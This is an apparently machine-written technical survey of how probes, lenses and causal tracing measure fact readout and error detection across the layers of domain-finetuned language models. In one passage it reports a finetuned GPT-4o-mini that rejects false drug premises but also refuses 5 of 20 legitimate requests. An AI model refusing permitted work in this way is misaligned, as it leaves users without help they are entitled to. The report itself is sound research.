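# Error detection and knowledge readout across the layers of domain-finetuned language models

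## Knowing a fact, stating it and noticing an error

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers pretrain the model on a large, mixed collection of text, and many then train it further on material from one field, such as medicine, law or finance, which is called domain finetuning. Developers usually do this to get more correct answers in that field, but it may not make the model better at telling wrong answers from right ones. That ability matters because a doctor who consults a medical model needs to know when to distrust it.

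Both abilities can leave traces inside the network. A model builds its answer layer by layer, and researchers who have its weights can record the numbers each layer produces, look for signs of the fact or the error in them, and do the same after finetuning.

### From question to answer

A model might be asked, "Which generic drug does the brand name Tylenol stand for?" The answer is acetaminophen, or paracetamol in Europe. A tokenizer, a small program outside the network, first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Tylenol" may become two or three tokens. The model then looks up a vector (a list of up to a few thousand numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. OLMo-2-1B, the small model examined in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), has 16 layers, and larger models have several dozen.

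Each layer does two jobs at every token position. An attention step collects information from that position and earlier ones, never from later ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms what has arrived. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ comes from attention and $m_\ell$ from the feed-forward step. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. For the feed-forward step Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, give the form $\mathrm{Act}(W_{\text{up}}x)\,W_{\text{down}}$. The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ compares the incoming state $x$ with thousands of learned patterns, the function Act turns each match into a strength,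 and $W_{\text{down}}$ holds the vector that each pattern adds to the stream when it fires.

In an idealised account, which real models follow only roughly, attention in the early layers combines the tokens of "Tylenol" into one name. Feed-forward layers further up then add what the weights store about the drug, and attention carries the requested property to the end of the question.

The answer comes from the last position after the final layer. There the output head, one more matrix, gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

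$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v \cdot h_L)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w \cdot h_L)}$$

Here $h_L$ is the final hidden state and $u_v$ is the head's vector for token $v$. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the highest-scoring token. If that token is the first piece of "acetaminophen", the model appends it to the text and runs again for the next piece.

Token position therefore matters as much as depth. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. The claim "layer 11 holds the fact" is incomplete unless it also specifies the token. To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the layer number by the number of layers, so layer 11 of 16 and layer 22 of 32 both lie at a relative depth of 0.69.

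### What finetuning trains a model to do

Continued pretraining keeps the original training objective but changes the text, for example to medical articles or textbooks. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. The model learns whatever improves these predictions, including terms, phrasing, facts and some passages word for word. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports a clear rise in verbatim memorisation after continued pretraining and no comparable rise after finetuning on exam questions.

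Supervised finetuning (SFT) works with pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $B$ is a batch of examples and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer token $y_t$ after the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Their training set is MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and each desired answer holds the right option with an explanation. The loss falls as the model gives these explanations more probability. Nowhere does it present a wrong answer with the label "wrong". A gain in error detection from such training would have to come as a by-product.

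Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does not require written-out solutions. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final result with an answer key, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. Bangera and Gupta tracked a model through this kind of training on grade-school arithmetic. In medicine, an exam key could serve as the answer key. The reward depends only on the final result, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

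Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which weights are trained, and trainers can combine it with any of these objectives. It freezes each matrix $W_0$ it adapts and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that $W = W_0 + BA$ (here $B$ is a matrix, not a batch). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly, which is convenient for before-and-after comparisons. Full finetuning lets every weight change. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used it on sentiment, translation and reading tasks in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*.

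A finished medical model has often gone through several of these, along with the general training that turns a pretrained network into an assistant. This makes it harder to compare models before and after finetuning, because "before" can mean different things. Among the medical models that Tanwar and colleagues studied, Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha descends directly from the pretrained Llama 3, so the difference between the two includes learning to follow instructions as well as learning medicine. MediPhi started from a version that already followed instructions.

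### Encoding, readout and error detection

Suppose a model answers the Tylenol question with "ibuprofen". We can't tell from the answer alone whether nothing in the model's hidden states points to acetaminophen, or whether a middle layer encodes the right drug and later layers still produce the wrong word.

From here on, a hidden state encodes a fact if a simple classifier trained on such states (a linear probe) can recover the fact from it, whether or not the model's answer depends on it. Knowledge readout is the step by which the encoded fact becomes the answer. Laubrock uses an analogy from the psychology of judgment, with two lenses in series. The first lens carries a property of the input into the model's internal state, the second carries that state into an answer, and either can distort what it carries.

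Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, make a similar distinction using only the model's responses. They sample eight responses to each question $q$ and compute the share of correct ones, $g(q) = c_q/(c_q+i_q)$, where $c_q$ counts correct and $i_q$ incorrect responses. They say a model encodes a fact if $g(q)$ exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that include the passage where the fact originally appeared. It knows the fact only if $g(q)$ exceeds 0.5 on all four questions that ask for the fact without that passage. Two of these questions follow the order of the original text and two reverse it, each in a different wording. In the drug example, a model would encode the fact without knowing it if it completed a textbook passage about Tylenol with "acetaminophen" five times out of eight ($g(q) = 0.625$) but failed when given acetaminophen and asked for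 the brand name.

This behavioural test works on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect, but its results do not translate directly into probe results. A probe may recover a fact that neither priming task brings out, and failing either test is weak evidence that the fact is absent.

In error detection, a model is given a claim and must judge whether it is true. Unless the wording gives the error away, the model can only detect that "Tylenol contains ibuprofen" is false by comparing the claim with the relevant fact somewhere in its computation. It may encode the fact but never make the comparison. The model must also encode the result and use it in its answer. For example, a probe might separate true claims from false ones in the middle layers of a model that then agrees with both.

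Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, found a gap of this kind with drug names. They tested five models from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 families, all of which had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in the group's earlier work. The requests treated one drug as two, such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol". GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller Llama model complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best but rejected only 21. When the prompt allowed refusal and reminded the model to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused for the right reason 47 times out of 50, so they could access the knowledge. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment examined only their text, so it cannot show whether an error signal was missing or was present but did not affect the answer.

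The same group then ran SFT on 300 such requests, each paired with a clear refusal. GPT-4o-mini's rejections of requests about cancer drugs outside the training set rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, while its scores on knowledge benchmarks hardly changed. But the finetuned model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, so part of the gain may come from a general tendency to refuse. A model that objects to everything would catch every error without distinguishing errors from correct cases, so most of the studies below report AUROC, the chance that a random error gets a higher error score than a random correct case.

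### Three things a model can be wrong about

Studies of error detection differ in what they ask the model, or the probe, to judge.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let a model answer freely, compare its answers with the known ones, and train a probe on its hidden states to predict whether each answer is right. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In both designs the labels depend on which mistakes the model makes, and finetuning removes some mistakes and introduces others. A detector for the finetuned model therefore has to detect a different set of errors than a detector for the original, and the task may be harder if the easy errors are gone.

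The error may also be in text that someone else supplies. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives a model medical answers with the question "Is this answer medically correct?" and probes the resulting hidden states. Bangera and Gupta plant mistakes in worked arithmetic, for example by adding 3 to a number or swapping an operator. The original and the finetuned model can then be tested on the same errors, which makes the comparison cleaner, but planted errors may not resemble those a model makes itself.

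An answerability judgment comes before there is any answer to check. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it can answer a question $q$ correctly and compute

$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{yes} \mid q) + P(\text{no} \mid q)}$$

from the probabilities of the two replies. With 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", $J$ is 0.75. They then compare $J$ with whether the model's answer is in fact right. A "yes" before a wrong answer is an illusion in their terms, and a "no" before what would have been a right one is an omission.

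Success on one target does not guarantee success on another. A model could predict that it will correctly name the drug in Tylenol, wrongly answer "ibuprofen", and still reject the sentence "Tylenol contains ibuprofen" when a user types it. The judgments should also be kept separate because the hidden state at the end of a question is the same whatever the model then writes. As Orgad and colleagues note, that state therefore cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when the model samples both for the same question. At best, it can reflect how likely the model is to answer correctly. Training can also improve a model's knowledge while making its judgment of that knowledge worse. When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on facts, accuracy rose in all seven, but the answerability judgment got worse in six.

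### What needs explaining, and with what evidence

The first question is at what depths facts and errors each become readable. The second is whether domain finetuning shifts either signal to other layers, strengthens it in the same layers, or leaves it unchanged. The third is whether the measurements are enough to answer the first two, since a probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it.

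Little of the evidence comes from domain-finetuned models. Tanwar and colleagues compare medical models with their predecessors layer by layer, but they study which parts of the network change, not errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues finetune models on medical exam questions and test the models' outputs, not their layers. *MedProb* (2026) has the closest design, probing each layer of paired general and medical models, but these models answer questions about images. All three studies concern medicine, which leaves law and finance uncovered.

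Most of the evidence on errors comes from related settings. Orgad and colleagues studied general models, Laubrock studied general models before and after their training as assistants, Fu and colleagues studied finetuning on trivia-style facts, and Bangera and Gupta studied one small model on arithmetic. No study appears to plot both how readable facts are and how detectable errors are across the layers of the same domain-finetuned text model. Any statement about how the two relate in a medical or legal model is therefore an inference from different models and different kinds of training, and a direct measurement could overturn it.

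## How the two abilities are measured at each layer

A direct measurement would plot two curves across the layers of the same model, one for knowledge readout and one for error detection, before and after finetuning. Researchers usually measure error detection with a linear probe and knowledge readout with a "lens", which turns an intermediate hidden state into words. Both tools can distort the curves, and finetuning complicates the comparison further because it changes which answers are wrong.

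### One probe per layer

A linear probe for errors turns one hidden state into one score:

$$s_\ell = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w_\ell$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b_\ell$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means "error". The language model itself stays frozen. Researchers run it on labelled cases, store the hidden states from every layer, and then choose $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer so as to minimise

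$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct case. Most add a penalty on large weights. With 4,096 weights and only 1,000 training cases, a probe can generally reproduce any labelling of those cases, including a random one, so only its score on cases held out from training counts.

Some studies use small neural networks as probes, but Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) chose a linear probe in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* because a more flexible classifier could succeed through complicated boundaries that do not correspond to any single direction in the hidden states.

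Orgad and colleagues measured how a probe's AUROC depends on which token is probed, using Mistral-7b-Instruct's answers to trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last generated token, and 0.85 at the end of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In Llama-3-8b-Instruct, the last generated token and the end of the answer itself differed by only 0.02. This matters for finetuning because a medical model may give a one-word answer where the original model wrote a paragraph. A probe at the last generated token could then score differently on the two models just because that token plays a different role in each.

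Goel and colleagues also tried averaging the hidden states over all tokens of the prompt, which contains worked arithmetic, sometimes with a planted mistake. This average includes the tokens of the wrong number, so the probe may pick up its digits before the model has compared them with anything. At the final token, by contrast, the AUROC before the first layer was exactly 0.5 in all five model variants, as expected if no information about the mistake has reached that position yet.

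### Working out AUROC

Suppose a probe assigns scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three wrong answers and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three correct ones. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three correct answers, which gives six pairs in the right order. The wrong answer at 0.4 outscores the correct answers at 0.3 and 0.2 but not the one at 0.6, which adds two more. The AUROC is the share of all nine wrong-correct pairs that are in the right order, so it is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair.

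AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. Unlike accuracy, it also doesn't depend on how common errors are, provided that the kinds of errors and correct answers stay the same. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. Using features from the model's intermediate predictions, they reached 78% accuracy for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 70% of the time for Llama 3 and 59% for Llama 2, so the classifiers improved on guessing by about 8 percentage points for the first model and 19 for the second.

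AUROC has a ceiling, however. Once every error outscores every correct case, a later layer that separates them further still gets 1. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, ran into this with accuracy when they probed Llama 2 for whether the text it had been given was factual or counterfactual. They switched to usable information, measured in bits:

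$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_\ell \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_\ell)$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the family of permitted probes. The first term is the average surprisal, $-\log_2$ of the probability assigned to the true label, for the best probe that doesn't take the hidden state as input. The second term is the average surprisal for the best probe that does. When errors and correct cases are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns the true label a probability of 0.6 then gains 0.26 bits, and one that always assigns it 0.99 gains 0.99 bits, although both have an accuracy and an AUROC of 1.

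Claims about the "best layer" also become less reliable when AUROC is close to its maximum of 1. For Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, Goel and colleagues list layer 22 as the best in one analysis, with an AUROC of 0.994, and layer 26 in another, with an AUROC of 0.995.

### Reading the answer before the last layer

The logit lens applies the model's own output head to an intermediate hidden state, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

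$$P^{\text{logit}}_\ell(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v \cdot N(h_\ell))}{\sum_w \exp(u_w \cdot N(h_\ell))}$$

As before, $u_v$ is the head's vector for token $v$, and $N$ is the rescaling that the model applies just before its head. Researchers count how often the right token ranks first at each layer. The method needs no training, but it covers only one token at a time. For example, if "acetaminophen" begins with a token that many other words share, a high rank for that token is weak evidence that the layer encodes the drug.

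The larger problem is that training fitted the head to the final layer's representations. According to the documentation of the software package *Tuned Lens*, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. In a toy model with two numbers per hidden state, suppose the head's vector is (1, 0) for acetaminophen and (0, 1) for ibuprofen. An early layer represents acetaminophen as (0, 2), and later layers turn this into (2, 0). Without the rescaling, the logit lens gives ibuprofen a probability of 0.88 at the early layer, even though that layer represents acetaminophen.

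The tuned lens adds a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $c_\ell$:

$$P^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(v) = \frac{\exp\big(u_v \cdot N(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)\big)}{\sum_w \exp\big(u_w \cdot N(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)\big)}$$

In the toy model, a translator that rotates (0, 2) to (2, 0) gives acetaminophen the 0.88. Researchers fit each translator by minimising its divergence from the model's final output $P_L$,

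$$\mathrm{KL}(P_L \,\|\, P^{\text{tuned}}_\ell) = \sum_v P_L(v)\log\frac{P_L(v)}{P^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(v)}$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible intermediate predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, gives figures for both lenses at every layer of GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers. He used 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted how often each lens ranked the actual next token first. A selection of layers, numbered from 0 as he does, shows the pattern:

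| Layer | Relative depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 0.58 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 0.83 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 1.00 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens and the logit lens agree at the final layer, where no translation is necessary. The tuned lens first passes a quarter of the final accuracy at layer 2 and the logit lens at layer 6, a gap of a third of the network. Balogh's tokens come from ordinary text, and many are punctuation and function words, so these figures show how the lenses differ, not where GPT-2 stores facts.

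The tuned lens, in turn, can overstate the ability of early layers, because its translator learns regularities from data. Before the first layer, the hidden state holds little more than the current token, yet the tuned lens predicts 3.5% of next tokens correctly, compared with 0.7% for the logit lens. Some of that accuracy may come from the translator having learned which words tend to follow which.

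Balogh also records the first layer at which the tuned lens ranks each correct token highest. About 47% of the tokens rank highest at some layer, but only 39% do in the final output, so at least 8% were right at some layer and wrong at the end. Average accuracy can rise across layers despite such losses, so measuring knowledge readout requires tracking individual questions as well as the average.

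Finetuning complicates both lenses. Full finetuning can change the output head, and therefore every point on the logit-lens curve. A translator fitted to the original model may not suit the finetuned one. Fitting a new translator for each model avoids that mismatch, but the new translator is trained to predict the model's final output, so it learns to predict "ibuprofen" if finetuning has trained the model to output "ibuprofen".

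### Comparing the two curves

Lens accuracy and error-probe AUROC can't be compared directly, so scores of 40% and 0.80 at layer 16 would not show that the layer encodes errors better than facts. The lens has to pick one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, where guessing gives an accuracy of almost 0%. The probe only has to rank pairs, where guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probe is also trained on labelled examples, whereas the logit lens is not trained at all and the tuned lens is trained without correct-answer labels.

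What can be compared is the shape of the curves: where each leaves its chance level, where it climbs fastest and where it flattens. One way is to express each value as a share of the total rise,

$$r_\ell = \frac{m_\ell - m_{\text{chance}}}{m_{\max} - m_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $m_\ell$ is either measure at layer $\ell$. An AUROC of 0.65 on the way to a peak of 0.80 gives $r_\ell = 0.5$, and so does a lens accuracy of 20% on the way to 40%.

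The logit lens understates what early layers encode, so facts can seem to become readable later than errors even when both appear at the same depth. A fairer comparison would train a probe for the facts too, for example to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question, and use the same token positions and number of training examples for both probes.

### When finetuning changes the labels

A hypothetical example shows how much the changed labels can matter to a probe for a model's own errors. A base model answers 530 of 1,000 questions correctly. Finetuning turns 130 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong, so the finetuned model answers 600 correctly. Suppose, for simplicity, that finetuning changed only the output head, so the hidden states at the end of each question are the same in both models.

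Now take a detector that was perfect for the base model. It reads the hidden state at the end of the question and gives 1 to all 470 old errors and 0 to the 530 questions answered correctly. Under the new labels, its scores fall out as follows:

| | Score 1 | Score 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong after finetuning | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Right after finetuning | 130 | 470 | 600 |

There are 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 340 × 470 = 159,800 of them, and the right answer does in 7,800. The remaining 72,400 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (159,800 + 36,200) / 240,000, or about 0.82. It has dropped from 1 even though the representations have not changed. A researcher who looked only at the two AUROCs might report that finetuning had damaged the error signal.

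Relabeling the questions with the finetuned model's answers and training a new probe shows how well a probe can catch the new model's errors. But comparing its AUROC with the base model's compares two different sets of errors. Suppose the 130 errors that finetuning removed were easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.95 against the correct answers, and the other 340 were harder, at 0.75. The base model's overall AUROC would be about 0.81. If the 60 new errors are also of the harder kind, the finetuned model's AUROC would be 0.75, even if each kind of error were as detectable as before. The changed set of correct answers could shift it a little further.

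Keeping only the questions whose label did not change removes this problem. In the example, that leaves 810 questions, 470 right both times and 340 wrong both times, and the old detector is again perfect on them. However, this discards the 190 questions where finetuning changed whether the model was right. The remaining questions are likely to be clearer cases, very easy or very hard for both models, which may inflate both AUROCs. The model's answer can also change while the label stays the same, for example from one wrong drug to another.

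Researchers can also plant fixed errors in text that both models read. Goel and colleagues did this with 500 arithmetic problems, in comparisons that did not involve finetuning. They changed a correct intermediate result, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten, and compared the 900 corrupted versions with the 500 clean ones. Because the labels stay fixed, planted errors are the best of the three designs for testing whether finetuning changed a representation.

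Planted errors are a poor substitute for measuring whether a model can detect that it is about to be wrong. At its best layer, Goel and colleagues' probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every variant, but its AUROC for predicting which of them would make the final answer wrong was between 0.47 and 0.53. A compromise would be to collect the base model's real mistakes and have both models read them. The errors would then be natural and the labels fixed, although the finetuned model would be reading mistakes it had not made.

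Whichever labels they use, researchers have to decide whether to train a new probe after finetuning or reuse the old one. Training a new probe tests whether the information is still there, while reusing the old one tests whether the representation has kept its form, as the similarity score CKA also does.

### Controls for memorisation and selection

A high score on held-out cases can still come from something other than the error. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how far a probe can get by memorising. Their probes had to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever it occurred, and trained a second probe on these labels. Selectivity is the difference:

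$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did almost equally well on the real task, but the network's selectivity, the difference between its two scores, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

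The control also changed the ranking of the layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. Layer-by-layer results for error detection could contain the same artefact if, say, certain drug names occur mostly in wrong answers.

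The control has to be adapted for error detection because a question, unlike a word, usually occurs only once. A probe trained on a random label for each question would learn nothing it could use on new questions, so the random labels have to be tied to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning, where some positions have a higher success rate than others. The study shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so that each position kept its success rate. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their scores. The equivalent in a medical study would be to shuffle labels within each specialty.

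Running the control at every layer shows whether it changes the shape of the accuracy curve. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small models trained on formal puzzles, control accuracy stayed at its baseline at every layer. On the parity puzzle, it stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached almost 100%.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task hardly resembles natural language. A word like "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. If finetuning on medical text makes drug names easier to tell apart, control accuracy may rise and selectivity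 fall with no change in the error signal. Reporting task accuracy and control accuracy, not only their difference, would show this.

Near-duplicates can also inflate a probe's score. If one question about Tylenol is in the training set and a reworded version is in the test set, the probe may classify the second correctly only because it was trained on the first. Grouped splits prevent this by keeping all versions of an item in the same set. When Goel and colleagues held out entire arithmetic problems in this way, the AUROC changed by at most 0.003, so duplicates had not inflated their result.

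Choosing the layer with the highest score can inflate that score too. With 32 layers, the embeddings and two ways of combining tokens, there are 66 candidate probes. Suppose each has a true AUROC of 0.70 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the estimates were independent, the highest of the 66 would average about 0.75. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Nested cross-validation avoids it by choosing the layer on one part of the data and computing the score on another. Orgad and colleagues chose their layer on a separate validation set. Plotting the score at every layer also avoids the inflation, unless the study then reports the peak.

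### Length, wording and improbable sentences

Planted errors often leave traces in the text that a probe could detect without doing any arithmetic. For example, a result multiplied by ten has one more digit. Goel and colleagues trained their probe on four of their five error types and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type in every model, including results that were off by one, which suggests that the probe had not just learned a separate cue for each type. Medical questions need a similar check. Researchers can train the same classifier on answer length, specialty, the letter of the chosen option and the form of the question, then count only what the hidden states add to its performance.

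The model's own output probabilities are another baseline. For trivia answers from Mistral-7b-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 from the lowest token score within the answer, compared with 0.85 from the probe. For Llama-3-8b-Instruct, the figures were 0.79 and 0.83. In these cases, most of the signal the probe found was also available from the output.

False statements may also simply be less probable text. Perplexity measures this for a text of $T$ tokens:

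$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published a widely used set of true and false statements, which includes sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could sort such statements by how odd they are.

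Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built a harder version. For each true statement, they filled the same template with every other value in the data, such as every other country for a city, and computed the model's perplexity for each result. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, a sign that the model knew it. They sampled false versions only from those with a perplexity less than 10% above that of the true one, favoring the most plausible. They then trained probes on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic.

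For Llama 2 7B at layer 16, mean accuracy over the five topics shared by both sets was about 83% on the original statements. On the matched statements it was 77%, or 74% for probes trained on the original ones. Accuracy on animals fell from 79% to 63%, or to 58% with the original training set, while accuracy on cities barely fell. The hidden states thus separate true from false statements beyond what overall probability explains, at least for some topics. But matching lowered mean accuracy by 4 to 11 points across the five layers tested and the two training sets, so improbable sentences can change the shape of a depth curve as well as its height.

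The same group then tested answers that the models had generated themselves. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept the questions with about as many right as wrong answers. Detecting which questions are hard does not help a probe here, because every question has both right and wrong answers. Average accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 did not exceed 60% at any layer of Llama 2 7B or OPT-6.7B. This is far less encouraging than the results of Orgad and colleagues, but Servedio and colleagues probed the last token, which is often a poor position, used older models, and excluded questions that a model consistently gets wrong. Their result still raises the possibility that probes for a model's own errors often succeed partly by detecting how hard the question is.

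Matching true and false statements does not remove every effect of wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed only the form of true and false statements, by adding typos and stray punctuation, altering the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a fall in AUROC could not result simply from testing a probe on text unlike its training data. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original Azaria and Mitchell statements and fell as the alterations raised perplexity. For exam questions, the decline was about as steep on those the model had answered correctly as on the full set.

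Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's representations of truth depend on how closely a statement resembles the model's training text. But typos may also destroy information by making a name unrecognisable, which would lower the AUROC even in a model with robust knowledge. Perplexity does not fully explain the results either, since translation markedly reduced the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity.

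Neither group tested domain-finetuned models, but their results suggest a confound for anyone who does. Continued pretraining on medical articles makes medical prose more probable to the model. If a probe then separates true from false medical statements better than before, the model may have learned more medicine, or the wording may have become more familiar. One check is to compare the model before and after this pretraining on several phrasings of each statement, some close to the training text and some far from it. If the gain comes from familiar wording, it should shrink as the phrasing becomes less like the training text.

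## At what depth facts become readable

In a general model without domain finetuning, a fact usually becomes readable in stages, roughly as in the idealised Tylenol account. It is readable first at the subject's tokens, in the early and middle layers. It becomes readable later at the end of the prompt, where the answer token tends to rank above the alternatives only in the upper layers. A probe at "Tylenol" and a lens at the end of the question can therefore give quite different depths for the same fact.

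### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Much of this account goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

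The clean run processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store every hidden state. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run uses the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researchers put the clean hidden state back and let the later layers compute from there. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it wins back:

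$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.30 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.17 after restoration. The indirect effect is then 0.12, or 48% of the 0.25 that the noise removed.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected so close to the output. The effect at the subject's last token was surprising because it occurred only about a third of the way up the network and several words before the answer.

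Meng and colleagues then restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. In another test, they restored a clean state but held the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. The low layers thus seem to matter because the middle feed-forward steps use their output. They concluded that these feed-forward steps supply the fact and that attention in higher layers passes it on.

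*Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same procedure to medical questions, looking for the states that restore the answer "tonsillitis" after noise has obscured the subject of the question.

### Doubts about what the trace localises

A large indirect effect shows that a state carries enough information to restore the answer, but it doesn't show where the fact is stored. The clean state at layer 15 might already contain "Seattle", or it might contain a clear enough version of "Space Needle" for later layers to retrieve the city. The test with the frozen feed-forward steps narrows the location to a range of middle layers, but not to a single layer.

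Meng and colleagues also tried to confirm the location by editing the weights there. They treated $W_{\text{down}}$ in one middle layer as a store that maps a subject to its properties, and changed the matrix just enough to insert a new fact. The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts, but ordinary finetuning of a single layer reached 99.6% on the same measure. A successful edit shows only that a layer can be made to produce a fact, not that it produced the fact before. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

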